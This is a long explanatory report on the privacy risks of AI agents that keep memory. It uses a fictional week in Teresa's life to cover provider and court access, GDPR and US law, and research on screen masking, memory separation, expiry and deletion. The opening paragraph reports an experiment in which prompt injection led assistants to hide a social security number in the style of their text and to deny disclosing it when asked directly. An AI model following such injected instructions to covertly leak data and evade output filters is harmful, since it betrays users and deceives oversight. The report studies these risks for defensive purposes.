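An attacker who can send the agent instructions does far better. In another experiment, the researchers used prompt injection to make a personal assistant hide a nine-digit US social security number in the style of its text. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model disclosed it when asked directly. Gemini never wrote the number out openly, but Claude also did so in 69 of its 70 trials, which a simple filter could catch.

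Output filters can't remove traces of a stored memory if nobody can see them in the text. The reliable protection is to leave a memory out of the agent's input when the task doesn't need it. For example, an agent writing to a school can't hint at a chemotherapy entry that was never in its input.

### Providers, courts and police

The company that runs an agent can see the data on its own servers without an attack. For example, some staff and contractors could open ChatGPT agent's screenshots. Teresa's protection against this kind of access depends on the company's access rules, its logs of who opened what, and how soon it deletes the data.

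Companies can also expose conversations to everyone. Jeong and colleagues mention misconfigurations at OpenAI and at xAI's chatbot Grok that let search engines list private prompts. Both cases became public in 2025. Users had created links to share their conversations, and many didn't expect strangers to find them through a search.

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations suing it, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case, and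 some of them might still be identifiable from what they wrote.

Police who know what was said in a chatbot conversation can try to find out which user wrote it. In a case that became public in October 2025, US investigators obtained a warrant for information about the ChatGPT user who wrote prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover agent.

These cases concerned chats, but a similar order could presumably cover screenshots and memory files on the same servers, including an agent's page about Karin.

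Deletion protects Teresa only if it happens before an order arrives. Encryption protects her from demands on the provider only if the provider doesn't hold the key, an arrangement Meta has promised for a future version of Muse. Storing the profile on her own computer would also keep it out of the provider's files, but police could still seize the computer. None of these measures covers the text that the provider's model has to process during a task, so her protection also depends on how long the provider keeps that text.

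## What data protection law requires

Encryption and deletion limit who can obtain Teresa's profile, but data protection law also governs whether a company may build one. The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person. National regulators can fine a company that breaches the GDPR's basic principles up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK has a very similar law. Suppose Teresa and Karin both live in the EU.

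### The European rules, applied to one week

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, behaviour or movements. An agent that infers from Teresa's hospital visits and tablets that she is in chemotherapy is profiling her, even though nobody asked it to make that inference. A plain list of her appointments is not profiling, because it doesn't evaluate her. Profiling is legal, but a company must follow the same principles as for any other use of personal data. Stricter rules apply to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which turning down a meeting would rarely have.

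| Rule | What a company must do | How it applies to Teresa's week |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones | The agent read the drug's name on Tuesday to place an order, not to label a payment on Saturday |
| Data minimization | Process only the data the purpose requires | Wednesday's message to Karin did not require a note about her lost job |
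| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires | Monday's screenshots have served their purpose once the new appointment time is saved and checked |
| Accuracy | Correct or erase data that is wrong | "In chemotherapy until March" records a guess as a fact |
| Protection by design and by default | Build these principles into the product and its default settings | Teresa should not have to find a setting to stop the agent from keeping her prescriptions |
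| Impact assessment | Assess the risks before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk | The provider should have considered a week like this before launch |

Whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one depends on how closely the two are linked, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences and the safeguards. Contextual integrity involves similar reasoning. Reusing Monday's new appointment time to avoid a clash the following week would easily pass this test, but labelling Saturday's payment with the drug's name would fail on almost every factor.

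European regulators have published nine warning signs for impact assessments, and two are usually enough to make an assessment compulsory. An agent with a broad memory shows at least four, since it evaluates people, handles sensitive data, combines data from different sources and uses new technology. Companies don't have to publish their assessments, so Teresa probably can't check whether hers considered the risk of aggregation.

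### What "necessary" means for an agent that helps with anything

Data minimization limits a provider to the personal data its purpose requires. A pharmacy's order form has an obvious purpose, but if a provider defines its agent's purpose as helping Teresa with whatever she needs, almost any fact about her might be necessary one day. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes this problem in its Tech Futures report on agents, which lists risks such as purposes set too broadly in order to accommodate general-purpose agents, processing beyond what a task requires, and the concentration of personal information in personal assistants. In a 2013 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, EU regulators had already said that purposes such as "improving users' experience" were usually too vague, and helping a user with anything is an even vaguer purpose.

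The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has read necessity strictly in two cases about Meta. In 2023, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. It doubted that personalising content on Facebook met this test, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. In October 2024, in a case brought by privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it held that data minimisation prevents a social network from combining all the personal data it holds about someone for targeted advertising without limiting the period or distinguishing between types of data.

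An agent's provider could argue that both cases are different because targeted advertising serves the company, whereas memory serves Teresa, who may have chosen the product for its memory. But in the second case the Court objected to storing data without limits, and that objection would apply fairly well to a memory that mixes health, family and money and keeps all of it indefinitely.

The most practical approach is to assess necessity separately at each step. The agent can't find the order button without reading the pharmacy's page, so receiving the two older prescriptions may be necessary if the pharmacy offers no narrower connection. Keeping the screenshot for a month and writing the drug's name into memory each need their own justification. If Teresa asks for a reminder to reorder, the agent needs to remember the drug's name and a date, but not the day unit. The GDPR's wording supports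 this approach, because minimization applies to every use of data, not only its collection.

### When an inference counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives special protection to data revealing certain traits, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may not process this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers data that reveals a trait only indirectly.

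The case began when the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money refused to file a declaration of private interests. The country's ethics commission published parts of such declarations online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. Readers can often infer the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, although the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that data is sensitive if it can reveal such a trait through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

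Teresa's agent arrived at Saturday's entry in much this way. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore can't defend the entry by saying it was only a guess or the profile formed by accident. In October 2024, the Court held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else. Tuesday's page was therefore sensitive before the agent inferred anything.

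It is harder to decide how likely an inference must be before the underlying data counts as sensitive, and the Court has not set a percentage. In the fictional medical example, regular visits to a day unit raised the probability of the condition to only 11%, while all three observations together raised it to 83%. On a strict reading of C-184/20, the calendar entry is already health data because it could reveal an illness. On a looser reading, it would be protected only once the agent had combined it with the information about the tablets. The strict reading would protect Teresa earlier, but it would also make a large part of any calendar or inbox sensitive.

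Screenshots make this worse because they capture sensitive and ordinary data as a block. The Court also held in 2023 that if a company collects both kinds of data in a block and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole block. Teresa can give explicit consent for her own health data, although accepting general terms of service wouldn't be enough. But if Karin mentions a migraine in the sisters' chat, the provider needs an exception for Karin's data too, and she hasn't consented to anything.

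Applied without limits, this rule would make it illegal to run most email services. The Court avoided a similar result for search engines in 2019 by applying the ban only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, used this reasoning in draft guidelines on web scraping in July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally does not automatically break the law, but it needs demonstrable safeguards before, during and after training. A summary on the website of Europrivacy, a certification scheme, says that there is no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment. An agent's provider could make a similar argument about a migraine that happened to be on the screen, but the argument would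 be much weaker if the agent then wrote the migraine into Karin's file.

Inferences are also personal data. The Court decided in 2017 that the term covers opinions and assessments about a person, so Teresa can ask to see, correct or erase the chemotherapy entry. Her separate GDPR right to take her data to another company is narrower. According to regulators' guidance, it covers data she provided or the company observed, but not data the company inferred.

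### Who is responsible for Karin's data

The GDPR does not apply to people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Under this household exemption, Teresa can keep an address book or read Karin's messages without any legal duties, and she can very likely let an agent read them too. The Court has interpreted the exemption narrowly, holding in 2003 that a personal website open to everyone falls outside it.

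The best-known limit on the household exemption comes from the Ryneš case of 2014. After several attacks on his house in Czechia, František Ryneš put a camera on it that also filmed the public path and the entrance of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom objected to the filming. The Court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered public space, although Ryneš might still have had a lawful reason to film.

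An agent that reads a family chat is more like a diary than like the street-facing camera in Ryneš. It becomes more like that camera if it records Teresa's screen all day, including video calls with strangers or a forum with thousands of members. Teresa would also lose the household exemption if she used the agent for her job.

The exemption protects Teresa but not the provider. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities. The extent of a company's obligations to Karin then depends on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process data, or a processor, which only follows someone else's instructions. A provider that used a screenshot solely to place Teresa's order could claim to be her processor. Meta would find it hard to claim this for Muse's pages on contacts, because Meta's own instructions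 require the pages and set what they cover and how often Muse updates them. Who counts as the controller isn't settled for agents in general. It is one of six themes on which the ICO asked companies for evidence, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

An agent that runs entirely on the user's own computer keeps Karin's messages away from the provider, which is good for her. But if no company processes the data and Teresa is exempt, Karin may have nobody to exercise her rights against.

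If the provider is a controller, it can't rely on Teresa's consent or contract to process Karin's data. It would probably have to show that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs Karin's rights. That is easier to show for reading a message in order to answer it than for keeping a permanent page about her. Normally the provider must also tell Karin within a month what kinds of data it holds about her and where it got them. A provider with millions of users would surely invoke the exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort. It would then still have to protect bystanders in other ways, such as publishing the information.

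Karin can also ask for a copy of her data, object to its use or request its erasure, but these rights are hard to use. She has to suspect that an agent has read her messages and guess which company runs it. She may need to supply her phone number so that the company can find her data. A full answer would reveal that Teresa uses the product, and perhaps what Teresa wrote about her. The company may withhold information that would harm the rights of others, so it would have to weigh Karin's request against her sister's privacy.

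### What regulators have said about agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on December 4, 2026, is the most specific official statement so far. The DPC warns that an agent connected to email or direct messages gains access to personal data on an unprecedented scale, and that the people the user corresponds with probably don't know about it.

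Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages, but promised not to after talks with the Data Protection Commission. The commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR. It also obtained promises from several companies not to train on sensitive data. It did not name any of the companies, but both Meta and OpenAI have their European headquarters in Dublin. These promises deal with training, so they wouldn't stop an agent from keeping a page about Karin. The commission says it is still examining other issues with agents.

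In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on November 24, the ICO says it told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Including the "wider public" matters for Karin because it extends the duty beyond Muse's users. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO is supervising Meta rather than formally investigating it, and the statement does not make clear what happens if the reports reveal a problem. The regulator took a similarly informal approach to Recall in May 2024, when it asked Microsoft about the feature's safeguards.

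Britain is still preparing detailed rules for agents. The ICO's Tech Futures report, from January 2026, is explicitly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. In May, the ICO (2026) promised a code of practice on AI and dedicated guidance on agents. In October, it announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the regulator's Richard Nevinson as saying of agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO and the regulators for competition, finance and communications also published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In a letter to ministers, published by the DRCF (2026) in November, the same four regulators set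 out what they expect of companies that launch personal agents.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, goes into more technical detail in the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the most thorough official document on agents. It treats an agent's memory as a data protection problem in itself, and lists threats including excessive retention, the profiling of an agent's users and a failure to divide memory into compartments. But the guidance is for organisations that use agents in their own work and expressly excludes use at home, so it doesn't cover Teresa's week.

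The EDPB (2026) said that it and the European Commission would publish guidelines in 2026 on how data protection law interacts with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

### The proposed Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Two of its changes to the GDPR could affect agents. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for a company that couldn't itself identify the person. Providers could have used this to argue that "lessons" without names, like those Muse's instructions describe, fall outside the law. The other would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out.

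The member states agreed their joint position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the new definition of personal data and kept the existing one. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had opposed the change. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

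The member states accepted changes that would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including sensitive data, subject to safeguards. noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, objects in *AI* (2026) that these changes create "massive loopholes for AI". Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would maintain high standards of data privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

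The exception's effect on agents depends largely on whether the final version covers only training. The Commission's proposal also mentioned the operation of AI systems, which might include an agent reading Karin's messages. Under the proposal, a company would have to remove sensitive data it finds, or at least keep it out of the system's output if removal takes disproportionate effort. This would be more realistic for incidental exposure than a complete ban, but a company could also use it to excuse careless capture.

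The reform is not yet law. As of late October, the European Parliament still had to agree on its position before negotiations between the EU institutions could start. GDPR-Omnibus' *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores politicians on the reform, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of parliament.

### The United States

In the United States, people's rights over an agent's memory depend largely on where they live. California and Maryland have both adopted data minimization rules, but their wording is quite different.

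California requires larger companies to limit their collection, use and retention of personal information to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another compatible purpose they disclosed. Under the law, personal information includes inferences a company draws to create a profile. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to see such inferences, even if the company generated them internally.

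California's statute is less helpful in two respects. Consumers can restrict a company's use of their sensitive information only if the company handles it to infer characteristics about them. That could exempt a profile built inadvertently, but would hardly exempt Muse, whose instructions direct it to infer unspoken goals. The right to deletion, as the legislature originally wrote it, covers information that a company collected from the consumer. The provider learned from Teresa's account that Karin had lost her job, so it could argue that Karin has no right to have that information deleted.

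Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. Companies may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service requested by the person the data is about. Collection of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. Read literally, the rule is a serious problem for any agent that opens an inbox, because Karin never requested the service that collects her data. Companies would also find it harder to define the purpose as helping with anything, since the product or service has to be specific. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so its effect on agents depends on whether that office brings a case.

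The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act nationwide against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In December 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive inferences drawn from location data, including inferences about medical decisions and religious views. A 2023 case is more similar to the storage of personal data in an agent's memory. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged, among other things, that Amazon had kept written transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data. A company might face a similar complaint if its agent deletes a fact from its memory but keeps the message containing it, and the company misleads users about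 this.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its questions covered how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers and began a year before Muse and Dots launched.

### Whether minimization can work for a general-purpose agent

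Some legal scholars doubt that existing principles fit agents at all. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen argues that agents pursue open-ended goals and create their own workflows, while privacy law depends on assumptions about consent and purpose limitation. If nobody knows which pages an agent will open, a company can't say in advance which data it needs. A strict rule might also prevent useful connections, such as between Teresa's groceries and her medicines.

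One response is to treat minimization mainly as a limit on use and retention. The agent could read whatever the task put in front of it, but the provider would have to discard what the task did not need and use what it kept for only one purpose. This fits how a screen-reading agent works, and the Spanish regulator's list of measures, which includes separate memory compartments and strict retention periods, supports the same approach. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* describes the guidance as mapping the GDPR's main duties onto features of agents such as memory, which suggests that the regulator considers those duties and features compatible.

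This reading is weak because it relies on the provider's restraint after it has the data. The companies in the Irish case held back only after a regulator intervened. Malware and court orders can also reach whatever a provider or a computer still stores. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* adds that assistants become more useful as they gain access to more data, so their makers will be tempted to weaken the controls. The campaign group asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer, and wants all training on personal data to be opt-in.

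The two readings conflict less than the debate suggests. Limits on collection are workable whenever a narrower capture would be enough for the task, so a provider has little justification for capturing the whole display when it needs only one window. The ICO similarly criticises agents connected to databases that their tasks don't need. Limits on use and retention must then cover the information that a provider can't avoid capturing, such as the older prescriptions on the pharmacy's page.

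Neither reading works well for products that record in the background. Tuesday's refill determines what the agent needs, but a recorder that runs all day has no such task by which to judge necessity. If its purpose is to let Teresa search her past, every screen is arguably necessary. Recall keeps such an archive on the user's computer, where the household exemption may cover it. Computer History sends its records to OpenAI's servers for processing, so OpenAI would need a more specific purpose than helping Teresa remember.

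## Technical limits on capture and memory

A provider that wants to discard the data a task doesn't need must first build software that can identify it. The software can hide part of a screenshot before it leaves the user's computer, or later limit what the agent's memory keeps, combines and retrieves. Researchers have built and tested both kinds, mostly with invented data and small models.

### Hiding part of the screen

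Masking requires a program on the user's side that receives each screenshot before the agent's model does. On Tuesday, it could process the pharmacy page in four steps:

1. Split the image into elements, such as the order button, the address and each old prescription, and record where each one is.
2. Judge whether each element is sensitive.
3. Judge whether the current task needs it.
4. Cover the elements that are sensitive and unnecessary, for example by pixelating them, and send the rest to the agent's model.

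The order button isn't sensitive, and the name of the drug is sensitive but necessary, so both stay visible. Teresa's date of birth and the two older prescriptions are hidden. All four steps have to run on a machine she trusts, because a cloud model would have to receive the whole screen before it could select what to hide.

Cen and colleagues built such a pipeline with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, and tested it on PriMobiBench. The pipeline used the agent's planned actions to help determine what was relevant to the task. The researchers compared it with two simpler versions: coarse masking, which covers sensitive regions without first splitting the screen into elements, and element masking, which covers every sensitive element whether or not the task needs it. They then tested how well five models could rebuild the invented people's profiles from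 the masked screenshots, and how well four phone agents could choose the right actions from them.

| | No masking | Coarse masking | Element masking | Element masking with relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes recovered by GPT-5-mini | 70% | 58% | 45% | 47% |
| Attributes recovered by Qwen2.5VL-7B | 40% | 30% | 17% | 21% |
| Relative drop in profiling, all five models | – | 17–26% | 35–58% | 31–47% |
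| Correct actions by AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 94% | 68% | 80% | 88% |
| Correct actions by GUI-Owl-7B | 81% | 53% | 64% | 73% |
| Relative loss of correct actions, all four agents | – | 27–34% | 15–20% | 6–10% |

Cen and colleagues' summary reports a drop in profiling of up to 58% and a performance loss of about 8%, but no setting achieved both. The 58% drop came from the weakest model without the relevance check, while the 8% loss is typical of agents with the check. The check still looks worthwhile, because with it GPT-5-mini recovered only two percentage points more of the profile and the agents regained about half of the correct actions they had lost.

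The protection from masking depends heavily on which model reads the screenshots. GPT-5-mini recovered more from masked screenshots (47%) than Qwen2.5VL-7B did from unmasked ones (40%), so a provider's switch to a better model could cancel out the benefit. Masking may also reassure people more than it should. In the researchers' small user study, 13 of 16 participants rated the overall risk as high when they saw unmasked screenshots, but only 5 did when they saw masked ones.

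The test counted an action as correct if it matched the recorded one, so it doesn't measure how many tasks would fail. Small losses at each step could add up. If AutoGLM-Phone-9B had to get 11 steps right in a row and its mistakes were independent, its chance of finishing would fall from $0.943^{11}$, or 52%, to $0.884^{11}$, or 26%. Agents can recover from many mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller.

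The prototype is also slow. It needed 19.7 seconds per screenshot on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, which would add more than three and a half minutes to a task with 11 screenshots. It used about 17 GB of graphics memory, which the researchers say compression could reduce to about 8 GB.

### How well models recognise private content

A masking program can hide only what it recognises. To measure how well models recognise private information, *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 241 recordings of agents working on Android phones and PCs, with 4,080 screenshots. Annotators marked the private regions and labelled each one's category, its level of risk and whether the agent's task needed it. The study then tested eight models on the same marking and labelling.

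| What the model had to do | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a screenshot contained something private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Find a particular private element | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Find it and get all three labels right | 8.8% | 0.6% |

To get credit for finding an element, a model had to reproduce at least 90% of its text and draw a box closely matching the annotators'. A slightly misplaced box counted as a failure even if it would have hidden most of the text, so these scores somewhat understate how useful the models would be for masking. The PC results are poor even allowing for that, and Teresa's agent works on a PC. Desktop screens are harder because they hold more text and often show several private items at once.

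Models did worst on items that are private because of what someone could infer from them. Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, found 11.1% of the identity details but only 2.4% of the items in the "Inferences & Profiling" category, and it labelled none of those correctly. The row for hospital parking in Teresa's budget would probably belong in that category.

Wang and colleagues also tested how masking affected planning. They replayed recorded tasks with private regions hidden, and GPT-5 scored each new plan from 0 to 4 on how closely it matched the model's original plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.98 on Android and 2.64 on PC, compared with 2.51 and 0.85 for the much smaller GUI-Owl-7B. In a separate test of where to click on Android screens, Claude's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.6% when black boxes covered the private regions.

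The researchers attribute the stronger models' planning scores partly to their ability to infer the purpose and structure of hidden regions. This ability helps an agent finish its task, but it might also help the agent guess what a mask conceals.

### Three designs for deciding what to show

CAPED, MaskClaw and PrivWeb make the decision in different ways. Their results measure different things and don't show which one protects best.

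| | CAPED | MaskClaw | PrivWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of decision | The phone, by design; the researchers' computers in the tests | The user's device or a trusted private server | The user's computer |
| What it filters | Screenshots and the task's wording | Screenshots | The page's code |
| Test | 28 tasks with planted private facts; 116 ordinary phone tasks | 832 reconstructed screens | 107 browsing sessions; 14 users |
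| Protection | Leakage score fell from 0.766 to 0.268 | 71.7% of decisions correct | 75.4% of private items detected |
| Cost | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.4% to 55.2%; 2.3 seconds per step | Effect on tasks not measured | 6.4 seconds per page |

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small local model to turn a request such as "send a beach photo to Bob" into a list of the apps and subjects the agent may need. The local model also replaces Bob's name with a placeholder, so the cloud model never receives it. CAPED then applies a default for each type of app, leaving settings pages visible, hiding pictures in galleries, and hiding both pictures and text in chat apps. It uncovers individual elements that match the list, such as the beach photo.

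To calculate the leakage score, another model searched the screenshots for planted facts that the task didn't need, and more sensitive facts counted for more. Hiding only names and other identifying text lowered the score from 0.766 to just 0.752, because photos, adverts and health charts stayed visible. A version that ignored the task and applied only the defaults scored 0.028, but it completed just 9 of the 28 tasks. The scores include only runs in which the agent succeeded, so a method can't lower its score by blocking the agent altogether.

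CAPED was less effective on the services most like Teresa's than it was overall. On the nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it reduced the leakage score only from 0.433 to 0.347. In these services, private messages and thumbnails appear next to the ones the agent needs, and an open-ended request such as finding a recent receipt requires showing many of them. CAPED also treats unrecognised screens as public. It assesses each screen separately, without tracking what earlier screens have revealed, so it doesn't address aggregation directly.

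*MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the user's own privacy rules, then decides whether to allow information, mask it or ask the user. For instance, it might leave an amount of money visible on an expenses form but mask a bank balance. The rules raised the share of correct decisions from 53.3% to 71.7%. Without them, the system did little better than masking every screen, which would have been correct 52.6% of the time. Even with the rules, it recognised only 37.7% of the cases in which it should have asked, and failed to mask 19.6% of those it should have masked.

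Asking too often does not solve the problem either. A cloud model given full context but no privacy rules recognised 97.1% of the cases that called for a question, but it asked so often in other cases that only 16.6% of its decisions were correct. It had also already received every screen.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a local model searches a page's code for private items, and the program removes them before the agent receives the page or a new screenshot of it. The program pauses the agent to ask the user only about financial details, ID numbers, online accounts and email addresses. It hides other private items without interrupting, unless the user allows access. Detection rates ranged from 63% for affiliations, such as employers, to 100% for addresses and health information. The system can't find text in embedded PDFs or in images that a page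 draws directly on the screen, and a pharmacy could present a prescription in either form.

Thirteen of the 14 people who tried PrivWeb preferred it to versions without its controls. But they seldom corrected items it had missed, partly because that would have required constant attention. One said that constantly supervising an agent might be more work than doing the task themselves.

All these systems leave private information visible when a task needs it, so the provider still receives the name of Teresa's drug. They also leave clues visible if they look harmless. In the MemJoin tests, breaking the links between records reduced disclosure even though every sensitive fact remained. A masking program that checks only for sensitive content would leave those links intact. Limits on memory have to deal with the information that masking leaves visible.

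### Separate stores and audience checks

The simplest way to separate memories is to sort them under headings. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this in August 2026 on PersistBench with seven models. A separate model sorted each user's memories into eleven areas, such as health, employment and finance. In the best version, it could also create new areas.

| How the model received memories | Leakage between areas | Failure to use helpful memory |
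|---|---|---|
| One unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Sorted under flexible headings | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories with wording similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points (reported in the study as 8.8%). DeepSeek V3.2's leakage, for example, fell from 69% to 55%. A fixed set of headings reduced leakage by 5.7 points, and a version with subheadings reduced it by 4.2. The fixed headings also slightly increased failures to use helpful memory, to 24.4%, while the flexible headings did not. Leakage remained high even with flexible headings because the models still received every memory.

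A stricter design would keep health notes in a store that a budgeting task can't open. As long as no task opened both stores, the agent couldn't combine Saturday's falling salary with the tablets. Someone would still have to decide where each fact belongs. Thursday's hospital appointment is both a health fact and a calendar entry, and the study found that sorting helped least with memories that span several areas. The calendar store could hold only "busy on Thursday", with the reason kept in the health store.

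Areas of life also don't determine who may know a fact. Karin and the school both have to do with Teresa's family, but Karin's news isn't for the school. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, published the same month, proposes a check based on people. The system labels each fact $F$ with its audience, $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$, meaning everyone who took part in the conversation where the agent recorded it. Before the agent writes anything, the system identifies the current viewers, $V$. The fact may enter the model's input only if

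$$V \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F),$$

which means that every current viewer was already part of the fact's audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it admits only public information.

| Remembered fact | Recorded with | Teresa alone | Chat with Karin | Message to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin has lost her job | Teresa and Karin | Admitted | Admitted | Blocked |
| Teresa takes anti-nausea tablets | Teresa | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
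| Her son can't eat nuts | Teresa | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |

The check happens before the model receives anything, so the message to the school can't reveal Karin's news through careless wording or a subtle hint. The check also ensures that planted text can reach only people who were part of the conversation it came from.

In tests on 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the model's input. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule, so the result shows that the software applied the rule correctly in those cases but is little evidence about real use. A review of the system's code paths is more useful, since a single overlooked route into the model's input would let forbidden facts bypass the check. The review found that every route blocked facts whose audience it couldn't verify.

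Merged memories are a difficulty. A summary about Karin may draw on several conversations, and the system can't tell which sentence came from which, so it withholds such summaries from everyone except the agent's owner. A system that recorded its sources could be more precise by giving each merged note the people common to all of its sources' audiences:

$$\mathrm{Aud}(d)=\mathrm{Aud}(p_1)\cap\dots\cap\mathrm{Aud}(p_m).$$

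Here $d$ is the merged note and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are its sources. A note combining Karin's news with Teresa's tablets would then be available only to Teresa.

The rule also blocks useful facts. The school should know about the nut allergy, but Teresa would have to mention it again or approve an exception. An audience check limits who learns about a profile but doesn't stop the agent from forming one. Because the agent's owner may see everything, an agent working for Teresa alone can still infer a diagnosis from her hospital visits and tablets.

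### Expiry dates

Giving each memory a limited life would keep the profile from growing indefinitely. In practice, many systems make old memories fade instead of deleting them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method based on a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how things wear out over time. In its usual form, a memory's weight is

$$w(\Delta\tau)=e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}},$$

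where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, $\eta$ sets how quickly it fades and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. With $\eta$ at 30 days and $\kappa$ at 1, the weight drops to 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90.

An entry's decay starts over each time the agent retrieves it. If the agent uses Teresa's chemotherapy entry every week to plan around her treatment, the entry's weight never falls below 79%. Entries that combine many facts are useful for many tasks, so the most revealing parts of a profile may fade last.

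Fading also doesn't remove anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that fading is the dominant approach to forgetting and points out that the right query can still retrieve a faded record. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a system that removes or compresses memories when they exceed a fixed limit and logs each change with a readable explanation. The log would help Teresa check what the system changed, but an explanation that names a deleted fact would preserve that fact.

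Deleting memories by age or use can remove the wrong ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that rules based on how recently an agent used a memory may discard facts that are rarely needed but essential. A user's nut allergy, for example, might come up only twice a year.

An expiry date tied to the memory's purpose would work better. The reminder to reorder tablets could expire with the prescription, while the record of the allergy stays until Teresa removes it. Any note that draws on several memories would need to expire on the earliest of their dates, or be rebuilt on that date without the expired memory. Otherwise the agent could copy an expiring fact into a newer summary and keep it indefinitely.

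### Deleting facts derived from other facts

Deleting a message can also leave copies of its contents behind. To measure how much survives, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an invented secret code, let the system build a summary, and then deleted the original message. When asked for the code, the agent, running Qwen2.5-7B, gave it correctly about two thirds of the time. An otherwise identical agent that had not received the code never gave it correctly.

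That result is unsurprising because the summary contained the deleted message word for word. In a harder test, the complete code was gone, so a deletion tool that searched for it would have found nothing. Only its three parts remained, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

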